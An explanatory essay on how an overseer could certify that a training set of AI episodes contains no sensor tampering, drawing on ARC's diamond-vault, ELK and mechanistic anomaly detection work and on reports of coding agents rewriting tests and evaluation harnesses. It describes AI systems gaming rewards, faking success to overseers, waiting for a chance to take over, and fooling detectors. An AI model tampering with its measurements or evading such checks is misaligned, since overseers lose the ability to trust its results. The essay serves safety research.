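# How to establish that a training dataset contains no sensor tampering, and why this is hard to verify

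## Why an overseer needs episodes free of tampering

Sensor tampering means making a measurement show success whether or not the desired outcome occurred. "Sensor" here covers any such measurement, including human ratings. Examples of tampering include making a security camera replay old footage of a full vault and rewriting a software test so that it always passes. The people who train and supervise AI systems rely heavily on these kinds of measurements because they often can't observe the outcome directly.

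Some proposals for catching tampering start from a set of past episodes that are free of it. An episode is one recorded run, consisting of a starting situation, the actions an AI system took, and the sensor readings that followed. A set of episodes is clean if good readings in it always came from good outcomes. An overseer (the people who must judge whether an episode went well, with whatever tools they use) can then ask whether the good readings in a new episode arose in the same way as those in the clean set. Building a clean set is hard because successful tampering produces readings that look just like success, so selecting episodes with good readings is not enough.

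Even an unsophisticated system can tamper. In *Heuristic Arguments*, Neyman (2023) describes how OpenAI tried to train a robot arm to grasp a ball, but the arm learned to position itself in front of the camera so that it looked as if it was grasping the ball. A second camera at another angle would fix this. Neyman, who works at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, thinks better observation is far from guaranteed to always be enough, because a sufficiently advanced system could learn to exploit any remaining loopholes.

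### The diamond and the cameras

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes ARC's standard example, a vault full of sensors and moving parts that protects a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the machinery well enough to stop a clever robber, so an AI system operates it.

The system is built around a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the system carries those actions out. People look at forecasts and judge whether the diamond seems safe. A second model learns to imitate their judgments, so the system can score far more plans than people could watch. The system then carries out the plan whose forecast scores highest.

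A person can follow some of these plans step by step, but many are much too complicated, and the owner can judge those only by the predicted video. Suppose one such plan lets the robber leave with the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video shows a diamond on its pedestal. People would approve of that video, and so does the model that imitates their judgment, so the plan gets the same score as one that kept the robber out.

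Tampering may score better than stopping the robber if the score takes effort into account. Mark Xu, who co-devised the example, gave a small version in a 2023 podcast interview with Daniel Filan. Five levers each cost a dollar to flip. Flipping the first three builds a wall that stops the robber, while the fourth and fifth each turn on one of the two sensors directly. A search for the cheapest way to get both sensors on will spend two dollars on the last two levers instead of three on the wall, and the robber will get in. Paul Christiano warns in the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* that where tampering is easier than achieving the goal, developers may inadvertently build very powerful systems that take creative actions to corrupt their measurements.

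The same thing can happen without any explicit search over plans. In reinforcement learning, developers let a system act, compute a reward for what it did, and adjust the system so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. If the reward comes from sensor readings, a tampered episode gets as much reward as one without tampering, and training reinforces the behaviour that produced it. This can start without anyone intending it and without the system wishing to deceive.

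The owner could install more cameras. Christiano and his co-authors think this is sensible but are unwilling to rely on it, because it may fail against sufficiently sophisticated plans and because it leaves the owner competing with a machine that is searching for ways to fool the cameras.

### What the predicted video leaves out

The predictor in this story correctly forecasts that the camera will go on showing a diamond after the theft. To do so, it has to account for the picture in front of the lens somewhere in its calculation. So the fact that would change the owner's mind is probably present inside the model, even though the predicted video does not show it. ARC calls the problem of getting a model to report such facts eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Christiano and colleagues put "knows" in quotation marks when they say that the predictor knows about the tampering. The argument requires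 only that the theft figures in the computation, not that the model has beliefs as a person does.

An obvious remedy is to train an extra output, called a reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. People supply the right answers for easy episodes, where they understand everything that happened, and hope the reporter also answers correctly in hard ones.

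A reporter trained on easy episodes might not answer truthfully in harder ones, because two different reporters fit the easy episodes equally well. The "direct translator" translates what the predictor represents into human terms. The "human simulator" answers with what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions. Both give the same answers when people understand what they are looking at, so the training data doesn't favor either reporter. Their answers differ once the tampering is good enough to fool a person, because the human simulator then answers that the diamond is safe.

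Labelling errors can make training favour the human simulator over the direct translator. Suppose people labelled an episode "diamond safe" when a robber had taken the diamond and doctored the camera. The human simulator reproduces that label and the direct translator does not, so the human simulator fits the data better on that episode. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge the problem but mostly set it aside, since their method already runs into trouble when people make no mistakes. It is harder to set aside for someone who has to assemble a real dataset.

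### Asking whether the picture has its normal cause

By late 2022, the Alignment Research Center had moved almost entirely to another approach, which does not involve asking the model questions. Christiano described it in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*.

Ordinary anomaly detection works on products. Xu's illustration is a factory that makes widgets. Nobody there can define a bad widget, but the average widget is good, so the factory measures each one and holds back any that fall far from the average. Mechanistic anomaly detection applies the idea to the way a model arrives at its output. Two forecasts may show the same diamond on the same pedestal and still come out of very different calculations. In outline the method has three steps:

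1. Collect episodes in which the diamond appears on camera and nobody has tampered with anything.
2. Find the mechanism inside the predictor that accounts for those appearances. ARC calls this the normal reason.
3. For a new plan whose forecast shows a diamond, test whether the normal reason accounts for the forecast. If it does not, flag the plan.

Christiano's argument for expecting a single mechanism starts from how unusual the pattern is. Millions of pixels form a picture of a diamond, several cameras show consistent views of it from different angles, and it stays put from one frame to the next. Random pixels would never do that, so something in the model must explain it. In a predictor that has learned a lot of physics, the explanation might be roughly that the diamond is a stable configuration of atoms, light reflects off it, and the cameras pick up the light.

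If a robber swaps the diamond for a replica between two frames of video, the picture does not change. But the explanation no longer holds, because the configuration of atoms on the pedestal did not stay stable. The picture is steady because the robber studied the original and made something that reflects light the same way. If the robber instead tampers with the camera, the explanation fails at a different point, because the camera no longer captures light from the pedestal. The method's main appeal is that the overseer does not have to know the trick in advance, whereas a list of known tricks would miss new ones.

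The overseer has to know that the original episodes were free of tampering. In the simplest version of the detector that Xu describes to Filan, every mechanism that operated in the training episodes goes on a whitelist, and everything else raises an alarm. If some of those episodes contained a doctored camera, that way of doctoring a camera is on the list. The detector would then treat it as normal, and the overseer would trust the result more than before. Christiano's fuller version allows for a small share of bad episodes, up to a limit that the overseer must choose beforehand. Choosing that limit still requires some knowledge of how much tampering there was.

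None of this exists as a working procedure for large models. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a more recent post giving one Alignment Research Center researcher's own view of the agenda, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional ingredient and describes it as mostly on the back burner. He writes that nobody has managed to turn the hope into a mathematically well-defined conjecture. The problem he describes concerns the second and third steps, where it is still unknown whether an overseer can tell one mechanism from another at all.

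### An assumption at the first step

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) openly assume the first step. In his 2022 ARC post, Christiano writes "I'll assume that we have a dataset", and specifies that in it the diamond appears to remain in the vault and always does. He later says that careful preparation of the training set may justify thinking that tampering in it is very rare, but he does not say what the preparation would involve. Neyman assumes a model that does exactly what its developers want on every input in a dataset, and then asks about an input outside it.

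Xu discussed the problem in the most detail, because his interviewer, Filan, pressed him. Xu said that a clean set in which the AI never does anything bad is "something I want to assume", and that they could argue about whether the assumption was reasonable. Later he raised the objection himself, asking, "How do you know that your clean set is clean?" He said that the matter was complicated and that he did not quite know what was going on there. He suggested starting with a system whose parameters are still random, because it cannot carry out any coherent plan, including tampering. But a useful set also needs episodes from capable systems, and he conceded that at some point one must be able to know that the system is not hacking the sensors.

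Assuming a clean set is a reasonable way to divide up the research. A theorist can study the second and third steps without having one, and if those steps turn out to be impossible, nobody will need a clean set for this purpose. But an overseer who wants to use the method must depend on the factual claim that the particular episodes in the set are free of tampering, and the detector's verdicts are only as reliable as that claim.

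### Tests in place of cameras

Developers already work with a close counterpart to the vault when they train coding agents by reinforcement learning on real software repairs. The agent receives a bug description and a copy of the program, edits files and runs commands, and earns a reward if a set of automated tests passes at the end. The repaired program corresponds to the diamond and the tests to the cameras.

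*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) illustrates tampering with the example of a model trained on test results, which may sometimes force the tests to pass instead of completing the task. The paper calls an episode a fake positive if every measurement shows success but the outcome was a failure. One of its datasets represents a vault in code as a Python list holding an object called Diamond. One check prints the list as text and looks for the word "Diamond". In some episodes the object is gone, but the code has overwritten the function that produces the text, so the word appears whatever the list contains.

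The researchers wrote the tampering in that dataset by hand, but real agents now tamper on their own. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, describes an automated review of one coding agent's training runs. The review found that the agent tampered with the evaluation harness (the scripts that run the tests and report the result) in 8.25% of runs, and with the tests' standard of correctness in 3.69%. About 60% of all runs passed, compared with about 41% of runs with harness tampering, so harness tampering was not associated with success in this environment, which the team had already hardened against some known shortcuts. Those rates still imply that nearly 6% of the passing runs involved harness tampering. The share of fake positives from this source could be lower, because some of those agents may also have repaired the program.

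Coding agents also take a shortcut that resembles sensor tampering but belongs in a different category. Xiaomi's technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes agents that download a published fix for the bug and build their patch from it. In the Qwen Team's data, runs in which the agent retrieved a solution this way passed 72% of the time, well above the average. A developer has good reason to object, since the agent has not shown that it can find the fix itself. But if the copied fix works, the program is repaired and the passing test results are accurate. An overseer could leave such a run in a clean set if they care only about outcomes, but not if they want to know how well the agent can program.

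The reward is the same in all these cases because the tests check only the final state of the program. The Qwen Team note that a false pass makes the reward too high and so reinforces the wrong behaviour. The software company therefore has the same problem as the owner in the vault example.

Roger and colleagues suggest where a clean set might come from. Developers often train a model to imitate human demonstrations before they optimise it for reward, and during that early phase people understand the model's behaviour well enough to rule out tampering. After optimisation, its behaviour may become too hard to decipher for overseers to tell which episodes contain tampering, or whether any do. The benchmark avoids this problem because its makers built the episodes artificially and know the true outcome of each. A developer with a store of passing runs from a capable agent has no record of the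 true outcomes. Reviewers can discard every run in which they recognise tampering, but any they miss stays in the set, so they have no obvious way to know that the set is clean.

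## What counts as a clean episode

An overseer who certifies a set of episodes has to say what the certificate covers. "No tampering" is hard to apply to a particular episode because agents are supposed to affect the sensors. A system that protects a diamond and one that doctors the camera both cause the camera to show a diamond.

Excluding every episode in which the agent caused the good reading would be too broad. An agent that locks the vault before a robber arrives causes the good reading, and so does one that hangs a picture in front of the lens. The rule would leave only episodes in which the agent made no difference, and those don't help in judging an agent that does something.

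A better rule considers how the action causes the reading. The lock keeps the diamond on its pedestal, and the camera shows a diamond because one is there. The picture changes what the camera shows without involving the diamond. Xu told Filan that he wants the diamond to appear on camera for the normal reason but to be in the vault for any reason. They tested this on a deliberately absurd case in which the agent can keep the diamond safe only by beating the devil at chess. No earlier episode involved chess, but if the agent wins and the diamond stays, the camera still shows it for the normal reason. The rule restricts only the last part of the causal chain, from the diamond to the reading.

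The rule also does not require good conduct. For one of their datasets, Roger and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 write stories about an AI system that must reach a profit target. The outcome is whether the money is really in the company's account at the end. Some of the fictional systems make money by hacking, identity theft or forgery. If the money arrives, the bank balance is accurate, so this is not sensor tampering. Others do tamper, by building a counterfeit copy of the bank's website and sending the auditor a phishing email, so that the auditor sees money that does not exist. An overseer may well want to keep the first kind of story out of a training set too, but certifying that the set contains no sensor tampering does not exclude it.

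### Outcomes and routes

There are two ways to define a fake positive. Roger and colleagues' formal definition depends only on the readings and the outcome. Their description of the detection task is causal, since it depends on whether tampering produced the good measurements. The two definitions usually agree, but they give different results for two kinds of episode.

Sometimes the outcome is bad, the sensors show success, and nobody interfered with anything. In another of the datasets, the task is to write a function that adds two numbers, and the tests check that 1 + 1 gives 2 and 2 + 2 gives 4. A function that doubles its first argument passes both tests but is wrong. Roger and colleagues reserve "measurement tampering" for failures that could not happen by chance and require "some 'intention'", so a wrong function that passes weak tests may not count. The distinction hardly matters for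 someone building a clean set, because the good reading still did not come from a good outcome. A detector that treats this episode as normal might also accept other wrong functions that pass weak tests.

An episode can also end well even though someone has tampered. Suppose the agent hangs its picture over the lens and no robber comes. The diamond is safe and the camera shows a diamond, but it would have shown one even if the diamond had been stolen. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a jammed wind gauge that always shows "no wind" and so is right on a calm day only by luck. The post *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* describes "messing with the sensors" as decoupling what people observe from the parts of the world they care about. By that standard, the picture is tampering whether or not a robber comes.

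Such episodes are easy to produce. When Roger and colleagues generated their vault dataset from random mixtures of protective and tampering actions, half of the data had the diamond present, every measurement positive, and at least one measurement that would have been positive without the diamond. They kept these episodes for training but did not score detectors on them. A detector of missing diamonds should pass such an episode, while a detector of tampering should flag it, and the researchers consider either kind of detector useful.

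If the set is meant to define the normal reason, the overseer needs the stricter standard, because an episode with both a diamond and a picture over the lens makes the picture one of the mechanisms that operated in the set. So a good-looking episode is clean if the outcome was good and each sensor would have shown a failure if one had occurred. The table applies this standard to several episodes in which every sensor shows a diamond.

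| What happened | Is the diamond safe? | Would each sensor have shown its loss? | Clean? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent locks the vault and nobody gets in | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent stops a robber from doctoring the camera | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent hangs a picture over the lens and no robber comes | Yes | No | No |
| A robber swaps the diamond for a convincing fake | No | No | No |
| The agent pays someone to doctor the cameras and a robber takes the diamond | No | No | No |
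| A robber doctors the cameras and takes the diamond while the agent does nothing | No | No | No |
| A robber swaps the diamond for an atom-for-atom replica | Depends on what the owner wants | No | No |

### Hard cases

Certifying that nobody interfered with the sensors is not enough to show that an episode is clean. If a fake diamond sits on the pedestal, the camera still works and records the light that reaches it, so a complete log of who handled the camera would show nothing wrong. In the code version of the vault, a rock as hard as a diamond passes the hardness check while the check itself stays intact. A real success can also be mistaken for tampering because something in it looks like a trick. In one example from Roger and colleagues, the protector puts a piece of shiny glass in the vault as a decoy, the robber takes the glass, and the diamond is still there at the end.

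An episode in which a robber swaps the diamond for a replica is harder to classify. In his post for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano argues that the normal explanation fails even if the robber copies the position of every atom. A diamond normally keeps its shape because small disturbances are not enough to move its atoms out of place. Here there was an enormous disturbance, and the arrangement stayed the same only because the robber engineered it that way. Whether the outcome was also bad depends on whether the owner should care about this particular stone or any stone of its kind, which no later inspection of the stone could settle. The certificate has to say which outcome it refers to. Either way, the episode should stay out of a set that defines the normal reason, because including it would make swapping an accepted way for a diamond to stay on camera. Christiano adds that he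 ultimately cares about realistic cases in which people appear to be safe, not about the wording.

An episode is not clean if the agent hires someone else to do the tampering. In Xu's example, an agent pays someone to smuggle in a fake diamond. An overseer who reads only the agent's own commands will see the payment but nothing that touches the vault.

An episode is contaminated if a robber tampers with the sensors while the agent stands by, even though the agent may be blameless, because the overseer has to certify a fact about the vault. Christiano and colleagues likewise want answers about objective properties of the outside world, which do not depend on what the AI is "trying" to do. The glossary of Roger and colleagues defines tampering as something an AI system does "purposefully". That definition suits the study of misbehaving agents, but it would allow episodes with a robber's tampering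 into the clean set.

An agent that defends the cameras causes the reverse problem, because its episode is clean but looks tampered with. The agent acts on or around the sensors, and there may be signs of a struggle over them. Roger and colleagues discuss a method that looks for traces of botched tampering attempts. They concede that it cannot distinguish an agent fending off someone else's tampering from successful tampering, since an overseer might plausibly have seen evidence of an attempt in both cases. A cautious reviewer would discard both episodes. The dataset would then have no examples of anyone protecting the sensors, and a detector built on it may flag such protection as abnormal.

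Filan raised a milder case that the rule does not clearly settle. Suppose two people watch the camera feeds and report whether all is well, and the agent keeps them healthy or helps them concentrate. The watchers are part of the sensors, so the agent has changed the sensors, but the readings now follow the outcome more closely. Xu was not sure how a detector would treat this. His fallback was to leave all sensor improvements to people.

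### Two sensors and a common cause

In the episodes that matter most, the overseer has only the sensor readings and cannot see how they were produced. An example that Xu worked through with Filan shows how much the overseer can infer from readings alone. A vault has a camera and a scale. The diamond is there in half of the past episodes, so each sensor reads "diamond" half the time. If the sensors were independent, both would read "diamond" in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of episodes, but both actually do in 50%.

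The difference of 25 percentage points is the covariance of the two sensors, a measure of how much they vary together, and it is the largest possible for sensors that are each on half the time. The natural explanation is a common cause, with both sensors responding to whether the diamond is there. Friedl and colleagues describe a more practical case, a drone with a camera and a laser rangefinder. The sizes and shapes of the objects around the drone affect both feeds, although a person could not make sense of the laser data.

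Real sensors also misfire. Suppose that the camera and the scale each read "diamond" by mistake in one episode in a thousand, independently of each other. Both then misfire together in about one episode in a million, so an explanation of the past set that ignores double misfires loses almost nothing. Under that explanation, the sensors never go wrong together, so it cannot account for a new episode in which an agent has manipulated both. Xu proposes to treat this mismatch as the alarm. If leaving out a mechanism barely weakens the explanation of the past set but makes the new episode impossible to explain, then the sensors agree in the new episode for a different reason.

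### The agent as a common cause

Filan objected that tampering by a competent agent is not a pair of coincidences. If the agent wants both sensors to read "diamond", and usually gets what it wants, then its aim explains both readings at once. The aim is a common cause in just the way the diamond is. ("Aim" need not mean anything mental here. An agent aims at the sensors if it selects its actions by their effect on the readings.)

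A small calculation shows how little the readings help. Take two sets of 1,000 episodes:

| | Clean set | Contaminated set |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond present, nobody tampers | 500 | 450 |
| Diamond gone, agent doctors both sensors | 0 | 50 |
| Diamond gone, nobody tampers | 500 | 500 |
| Camera reads "diamond" | 500 | 500 |
| Scale reads "diamond" | 500 | 500 |
| Both read "diamond" | 500 | 500 |

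The overseer sees only the last three rows, which are identical for both sets. They would still be identical if the agent had tampered with all 500 good-looking episodes. Checking the pedestal would reveal a difference. In the clean set, the scale does not help predict the camera once one knows whether the diamond is there. In the contaminated set, the scale still predicts the camera perfectly among the 550 episodes without a diamond, because the agent turned both on in the same 50 episodes. But an overseer who could reliably check the pedestal would not need the detector.

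If the contaminated set defines the normal reason for the sensors to agree, then a full explanation of their agreement includes the fact that the agent succeeded in making them agree. A new episode in which the agent tampers with both sensors fits that explanation, so the detector has no basis for flagging it.

Xu replied to Filan that an explanation has to be more detailed than "the AI wanted it", because the agent has to act on both the camera and the scale to get the readings it wants. If the past set contains no case where both were manipulated together, the explanation of that set can leave out the combination. Xu admitted that "the AI wanted X, therefore X" is a compelling kind of argument and that he found the area confusing. His answer works only if joint manipulation was absent or very rare in the past set.

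The explanation's level of detail matters even when every outcome in the set was good. Three of the five levers build a wall, and the other two turn on one sensor each. If the sensor levers cost two dollars each and the wall levers one dollar each in all past episodes, an agent that looks for the cheapest way to turn on both sensors will spend three dollars on the wall every time, rather than four on the sensors. The diamond is always safe, and no reading in the set is misleading. If the price of each sensor lever then drops to one dollar, the agent switches to them. The coarse explanation, that the agent took the cheapest way to get both readings, fits both the old episodes and the new one. The finer explanation, that a wall stopped the robber and the diamond stayed where it was, fits only the old episodes.

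Filan had raised a general form of this worry earlier in the interview. If reasoning is described abstractly enough, an agent that is always waiting for its chance to take over reasons the same way before and after the chance comes. Xu called the objection "extremely valid", but he hopes that a proper explanation would have to be more detailed. He gives the example of an agent that checks each day whether day 50 has arrived, and behaves well if it has not. If the overseer's episodes stop at day 40, any explanation of the good behaviour must include the fact that the check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes, which is enough to raise an alarm. The price comparison between the wall and the sensors would expose the agent in the same way. This suggests that a dataset produced by a misaligned agent could still be usable, but the argument depends on a precise account of explanation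 that nobody has yet supplied.

Xu also suggested leaving the agent out. A predictor takes a plan as input and forecasts the readings, so the overseer can ask why the plan leads to these readings without asking why the agent chose it. This works well for the set in which the agent always built a wall, because every route from the levers to the sensors there runs through the diamond. It works less well for the contaminated set, because Christiano's explanations draw on properties of the model's inputs as well as its parameters. If 50 of those inputs are plans that tamper with both sensors together, the agent's aim still shows up as a regularity in the plans, and an explanation can draw on that.

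### Where the histories of the sensors meet

In an Alignment Research Center post, Christiano proposes a way to pick out "the diamond is safe" without having to define it. The method uses two sensors, a camera and the pressure plate under the diamond, and traces the causes of each reading backwards to the first event that both histories share. If nobody tries to steal the diamond, or if someone tries and the agent stops them with a clever defence, the histories meet at the diamond being safe. If a robber tampers with the camera and with the plate, they do not meet there. With only one sensor, nothing would single out one stage of the causal chain, so the normal reason for a good reading could be "no robber came" just as well as "the diamond is safe".

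To turn this into a test, the overseer starts with a full explanation of why the sensors agree in the set, then looks for a partial explanation that keeps only some of the mechanisms. The partial explanation must still account for nearly all of the agreement in the set and for each individual sensor's reading in the new episode. Within those limits, it should account for as little as possible of the sensors' agreement in the new episode.

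Suppose the new episode contains a clever defence. To explain either sensor's reading, the explanation must include the defence keeping the diamond safe. Explaining the set already requires the link from a safe diamond to the sensors' agreement, so the agreement is explained too and the plan passes. Now suppose the episode contains a tampering robber. The explanation can include his effects on the camera and the plate but omit any link from his tampering to their agreement, because explaining the set never required that link. The agreement is left unexplained and the plan is flagged.

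Christiano also proposes a miniature version in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. A "glider" is a small pattern that travels diagonally across the grid. Two sensors sit on one diagonal, and in every training example where the second fires exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has passed over both. An agent that can launch gliders from the edge could instead send two, timed to look like one. The experimenter can guarantee a clean training set because they can inspect every cell, but the vault's owner can't inspect the vault this completely.

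The proposal assumes that joint tampering is rare enough in the training set for the explanation to leave it out. In the contaminated set above, the agent had tampered with both sensors in a tenth of the episodes where both read "diamond". An overseer who requires the explanation to account for 99% of the agreement therefore has to keep the link from tampering to agreement, and so accepts tampering as a common cause of the readings alongside the diamond.

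Tampering also has to come in separable pieces. Roger and colleagues say they are more confident of handling tampering that consists of separate parts than tampering that interferes with all measurements at once. One action in their vault dataset affects every sensor at once by replacing the whole vault with a fake that has similar properties. A fake diamond with the right look and weight poses the same problem, because the camera and plate readings both depend on the object on the pedestal. A detector could flag the fake only if the explanation of the set depends on the same object having stayed there over time, as Christiano assumes in his discussion of swaps. He wrote in 2022 that whether the approach works depends on unresolved details of explanation, and that his group had mostly set it aside until those were settled.

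### Three claims about a set

Calling a dataset clean can mean that few of its good-looking episodes are fake positives, that none are, or that none came from an agent trying to tamper with the sensors.

Christiano's fuller detector only requires fake positives to be few, because it treats any mechanism small enough to fall within the overseer's chosen tolerance as suspect. The overseer's claim is about the rate of fake positives, so they can be wrong about individual episodes as long as the total stays within that tolerance.

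Xu's whitelist detector needs a set with no fake positives. The set must also meet the stricter standard of cleanliness, because a picture over the lens would be whitelisted even if the diamond was safe behind it. Roger and colleagues test methods that likewise treat every measurement in the trusted set as true. They considered including labelled examples of tampering but judged this unrealistic, because the labels would have to come from another measurement, such as human judgment. They want methods that work even when that measurement can be fooled.

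Christiano points out that the best explanation of the predictor's forecasts may include tampering even if no episode in the training set does, because tampering may still have some probability in the situations from which the set was drawn. A predictor that has learned how cameras work can account for the possibility that someone has doctored one, even if no one did so in the training episodes.

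The strongest claim, that no agent aimed at the sensors, matters when the overseer wants to vouch for the agent as well as its results. Checking outcomes more carefully cannot establish this claim, as the example of the agent that built walls because they were cheap shows. Friedl and colleagues prove a related result about training an AI system to answer questions honestly. An honest system and one that gives whatever answers its evaluators would mark as true can earn the same feedback, just as the direct translator and the human simulator can. No training strategy that depends only on feedback about behaviour can therefore guarantee the honest system, even with perfect feedback. Such training may still happen to produce an honest system, and the theorem does not cover methods that look at a system's internal workings.

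An overseer who asks only whether a given plan produces good readings by keeping the diamond safe does not need the strongest claim, the one about the agents' aims, as long as no plan in the dataset tampers. That claim is harder to do without if the overseer asks whether an agent still chooses its plans for the same reason as before, because the dataset then also defines what counts as a normal way of choosing. The record of outcomes cannot support a claim about aims, so the overseer needs other evidence, such as knowledge that the agents behind the episodes were incapable of aiming at the sensors.

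## Checking episodes one by one

The obvious way to build a clean set is to inspect the episodes that look good and discard any that involve tampering. For a coding agent's run, an auditor would read the commands, compare the edited files with the originals, and try the repaired program on inputs that the tests did not cover. For the vault, the auditor would review the agent's actions and then look at the pedestal. These checks catch a good deal of tampering. For example, an agent that rewrites a test so that it always passes usually leaves the rewritten test behind, where anyone who opens the file can see it.

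Checking episodes one by one is harder when the auditor does not fully understand them. In the benchmark by Roger and colleagues, such episodes make up the untrusted set. Some may contain tampering, and no labels show which ones do. The researchers describe the core difficulty of their problem as the overseer's inability to get the true outcomes for even part of this set, because people don't understand the cases in it.

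### The circularity

The case against inspection runs as follows:

1. To certify a good-looking episode, the auditor has to tell real success from fake success.
2. The sensor readings are no help, because they look the same in both cases.
3. The auditor therefore needs some other check. If that check is unreliable, nobody knows that the set is clean. If it is reliable, the overseer can apply it directly to new episodes and has no use for a clean set.

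This is not decisive, because real checks differ in cost and speed, and most work better on some episodes than on others. An overseer can also end up with some clean episodes without sorting every episode correctly, and can look beyond the original readings, for instance by getting help from AI systems or adding sensors that the agent cannot reach.

### Slow checks on a few episodes

A check can be reliable and still be too slow to replace a detector. The vault's owner could close the vault for a day and have a jeweller examine the stone. A software company could pay a senior engineer to spend a day writing new tests for a single run. Neither could do this for every episode, but they might be able to check a few hundred and use those as the clean set for a fast detector.

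Another limit of the jeweller's check is that it can happen only after the system has carried out its plan, whereas a detector that works on forecasts can reject the plan beforehand. Roger and colleagues point out that measuring results afterwards does not protect against an action that could be extremely dangerous the first time anyone runs it. An overseer with a perfect but slow check would therefore still have a use for a clean set.

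But the overseer still has to find a slow check that works, and putting more resources into a check does not guarantee that it does. In a favourable case described by Roger and colleagues, an AI system operates a power plant. It might trade electricity instead of generating any, or hack the meters, but people can establish within days whether the plant generates power. Their unfavourable case is alignment research done by an AI system. People may be unable to recognise good work there until someone has a complete solution, so an auditor might learn no more from a week of study than from an hour.

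For many tasks, a slow check probably works on the simpler episodes but not on the complicated ones. The overseer would then have a set of simple episodes free of tampering, but would have to hope that good sensor readings arise in the same way in the complicated ones.

### What a spotless sample proves

Suppose the auditors examine a random sample of good-looking episodes and find no tampering. What this implies about the rest depends on three quantities. Let *n* be the number of episodes they examine, *c* the contamination rate (the share of good-looking episodes that are fake positives), and *d* the chance that an auditor who examines a fake positive recognises it. Each episode in the sample then has a chance of *c·d* of turning out to be a recognised fake. The chance that the auditors find none is

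(1 − *c·d*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*n·c·d*)

This falls to 5% when *n·c·d* is about 3. If the contamination rate were higher than 3/(*n·d*), the auditors would have found at least one fake positive more than 95% of the time. So 3/(*n·d*) is a 95% upper bound on the contamination rate. For a spotless sample of 3,000 episodes it works out like this:

| Chance of recognising a fake positive (*d*) | Upper bound on the contamination rate |
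|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 10% |
| 0 | None |

In the last row the auditors would find nothing even if every episode in the sample were fake.

A larger sample can make up for a low *d*. With *d* at 0.1, the auditors need to check 30,000 episodes and find no tampering to bring the bound back down to 0.1%. If each episode takes an engineer one working day, that is about 120 years of work, compared with 12 years for 3,000 episodes. But if the overseer doesn't know *d*, no sample size is enough to establish the bound.

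The calculation also requires that the auditors find no fake positives. If they find one, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7. It stays at 4.7 even if they remove that episode, because the bound is about the episodes nobody examined, and the discovery is evidence about those.

Veterinarians have the same problem when a country wants to show that its animals are free of a disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* explains that certainty would require both a perfect test and testing every animal, and that neither is possible. The formulas for this purpose in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* all allow for a test that misses some infected animals.

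A veterinarian can estimate how often a test misses infections by trying it on animals known to be infected, although the estimate may not hold in the field. *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV* reports that one antibody test for this cattle disease had a sensitivity (the equivalent of *d*) of 83% under experimental conditions, 59% in a preliminary field study in Bulgaria, and 75–80% in later trials in Serbia and North Macedonia. These differences change the bound very little. For 3,000 animals, it would be 0.12% at the highest sensitivity and 0.17% at the lowest. An overseer of AI agents has no reason to expect such a small gap, because *d* could be close to 1 for one kind of tampering and zero for another.

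### Planted examples

The overseer can estimate *d* by planting episodes, which serve the same purpose as the experimental herd. The overseer constructs some fake positives, mixes them in with the other episodes, and counts how many the auditors catch. If they catch 45 out of 50, *d* is about 0.9 for tampering of that kind.

However, the overseer can plant only tampering they have thought of, and a clean set is most useful against tricks that nobody has thought of. Suppose auditors recognise 90% of the fake positives that use tricks the overseer could have invented, and none of the others. They will score 90% on the planted episodes regardless of how many of the unplanted fake positives use such tricks, but *d* depends on that share. If half of them do, *d* is 0.45, and a sample of 3,000 in which auditors find no fake positives gives a bound of 0.22%. If only one in a hundred does, *d* is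 0.009 and the same sample gives a bound of 11%.

Planting tampered examples can therefore show that an audit is bad more reliably than it can show that an audit is good. Auditors who miss half of the planted examples are unlikely to do better with subtler tampering.

Roger and colleagues also suspect that people may be unable to construct fake positives in complicated situations while still understanding them well enough to know the true outcome. They think people could probably produce partial tampering, which fools some of the sensors, even where fooling all of them is too difficult. But an auditor who can detect partial tampering won't necessarily detect complete tampering, because there is no disagreement between sensors to notice.

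They also suggest training a model under an objective that encourages tampering, perhaps in a simplified environment where tampering does less harm, and recording what it does. They propose this as a source of data for detectors, but it could also supply test cases for auditors. The model might find tricks that no person would think of. The overseer would still need some way to tell which attempts succeeded, and the tricks that work in a simplified environment may not be the ones an agent uses in the real one.

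### A million good samples

Xu told Filan that if an AI system has never murdered anyone in a million samples, its rate of doing so can't be much more than one in a million, because otherwise "you would've seen it happen". This is the bound above with *d* equal to 1, which gives three in a million. If the auditors recognise only one case in a hundred, the rate could be as high as three in ten thousand.

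Earlier in the interview, Xu described a case in which *d* is zero. An AI system kills nearly everyone and hacks every camera and heartbeat sensor so completely that a lone survivor, locked in a box with access to all the sensors ever made, could not tell what had happened. A million good-looking samples would give no upper bound on how often that happens.

Xu was making a point about false alarms. He had just said he was assuming the set was clean, so he wasn't claiming that a large sample shows it. If new episodes come from the same distribution as the million old ones, a mechanism that occurs much more often than once in a million has very probably turned up already. It will then be on the detector's whitelist and won't raise an alarm.

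That reasoning applies equally to bad mechanisms. If a form of tampering occurs in one episode in a thousand and no auditor can recognise it, a set of 100 episodes has about a 90% chance of containing none. A set of a million will contain about a thousand cases, and the detector will treat them as normal. An overseer who wants few false alarms needs a large set, but a larger set is more likely to contain tampering that auditors can't recognise.

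### Discarding every doubtful episode

An overseer who has plenty of episodes doesn't have to decide whether a puzzling one is real or fake. They can throw it out and keep only the episodes they feel sure about. Losing some good episodes does little harm if enough remain.

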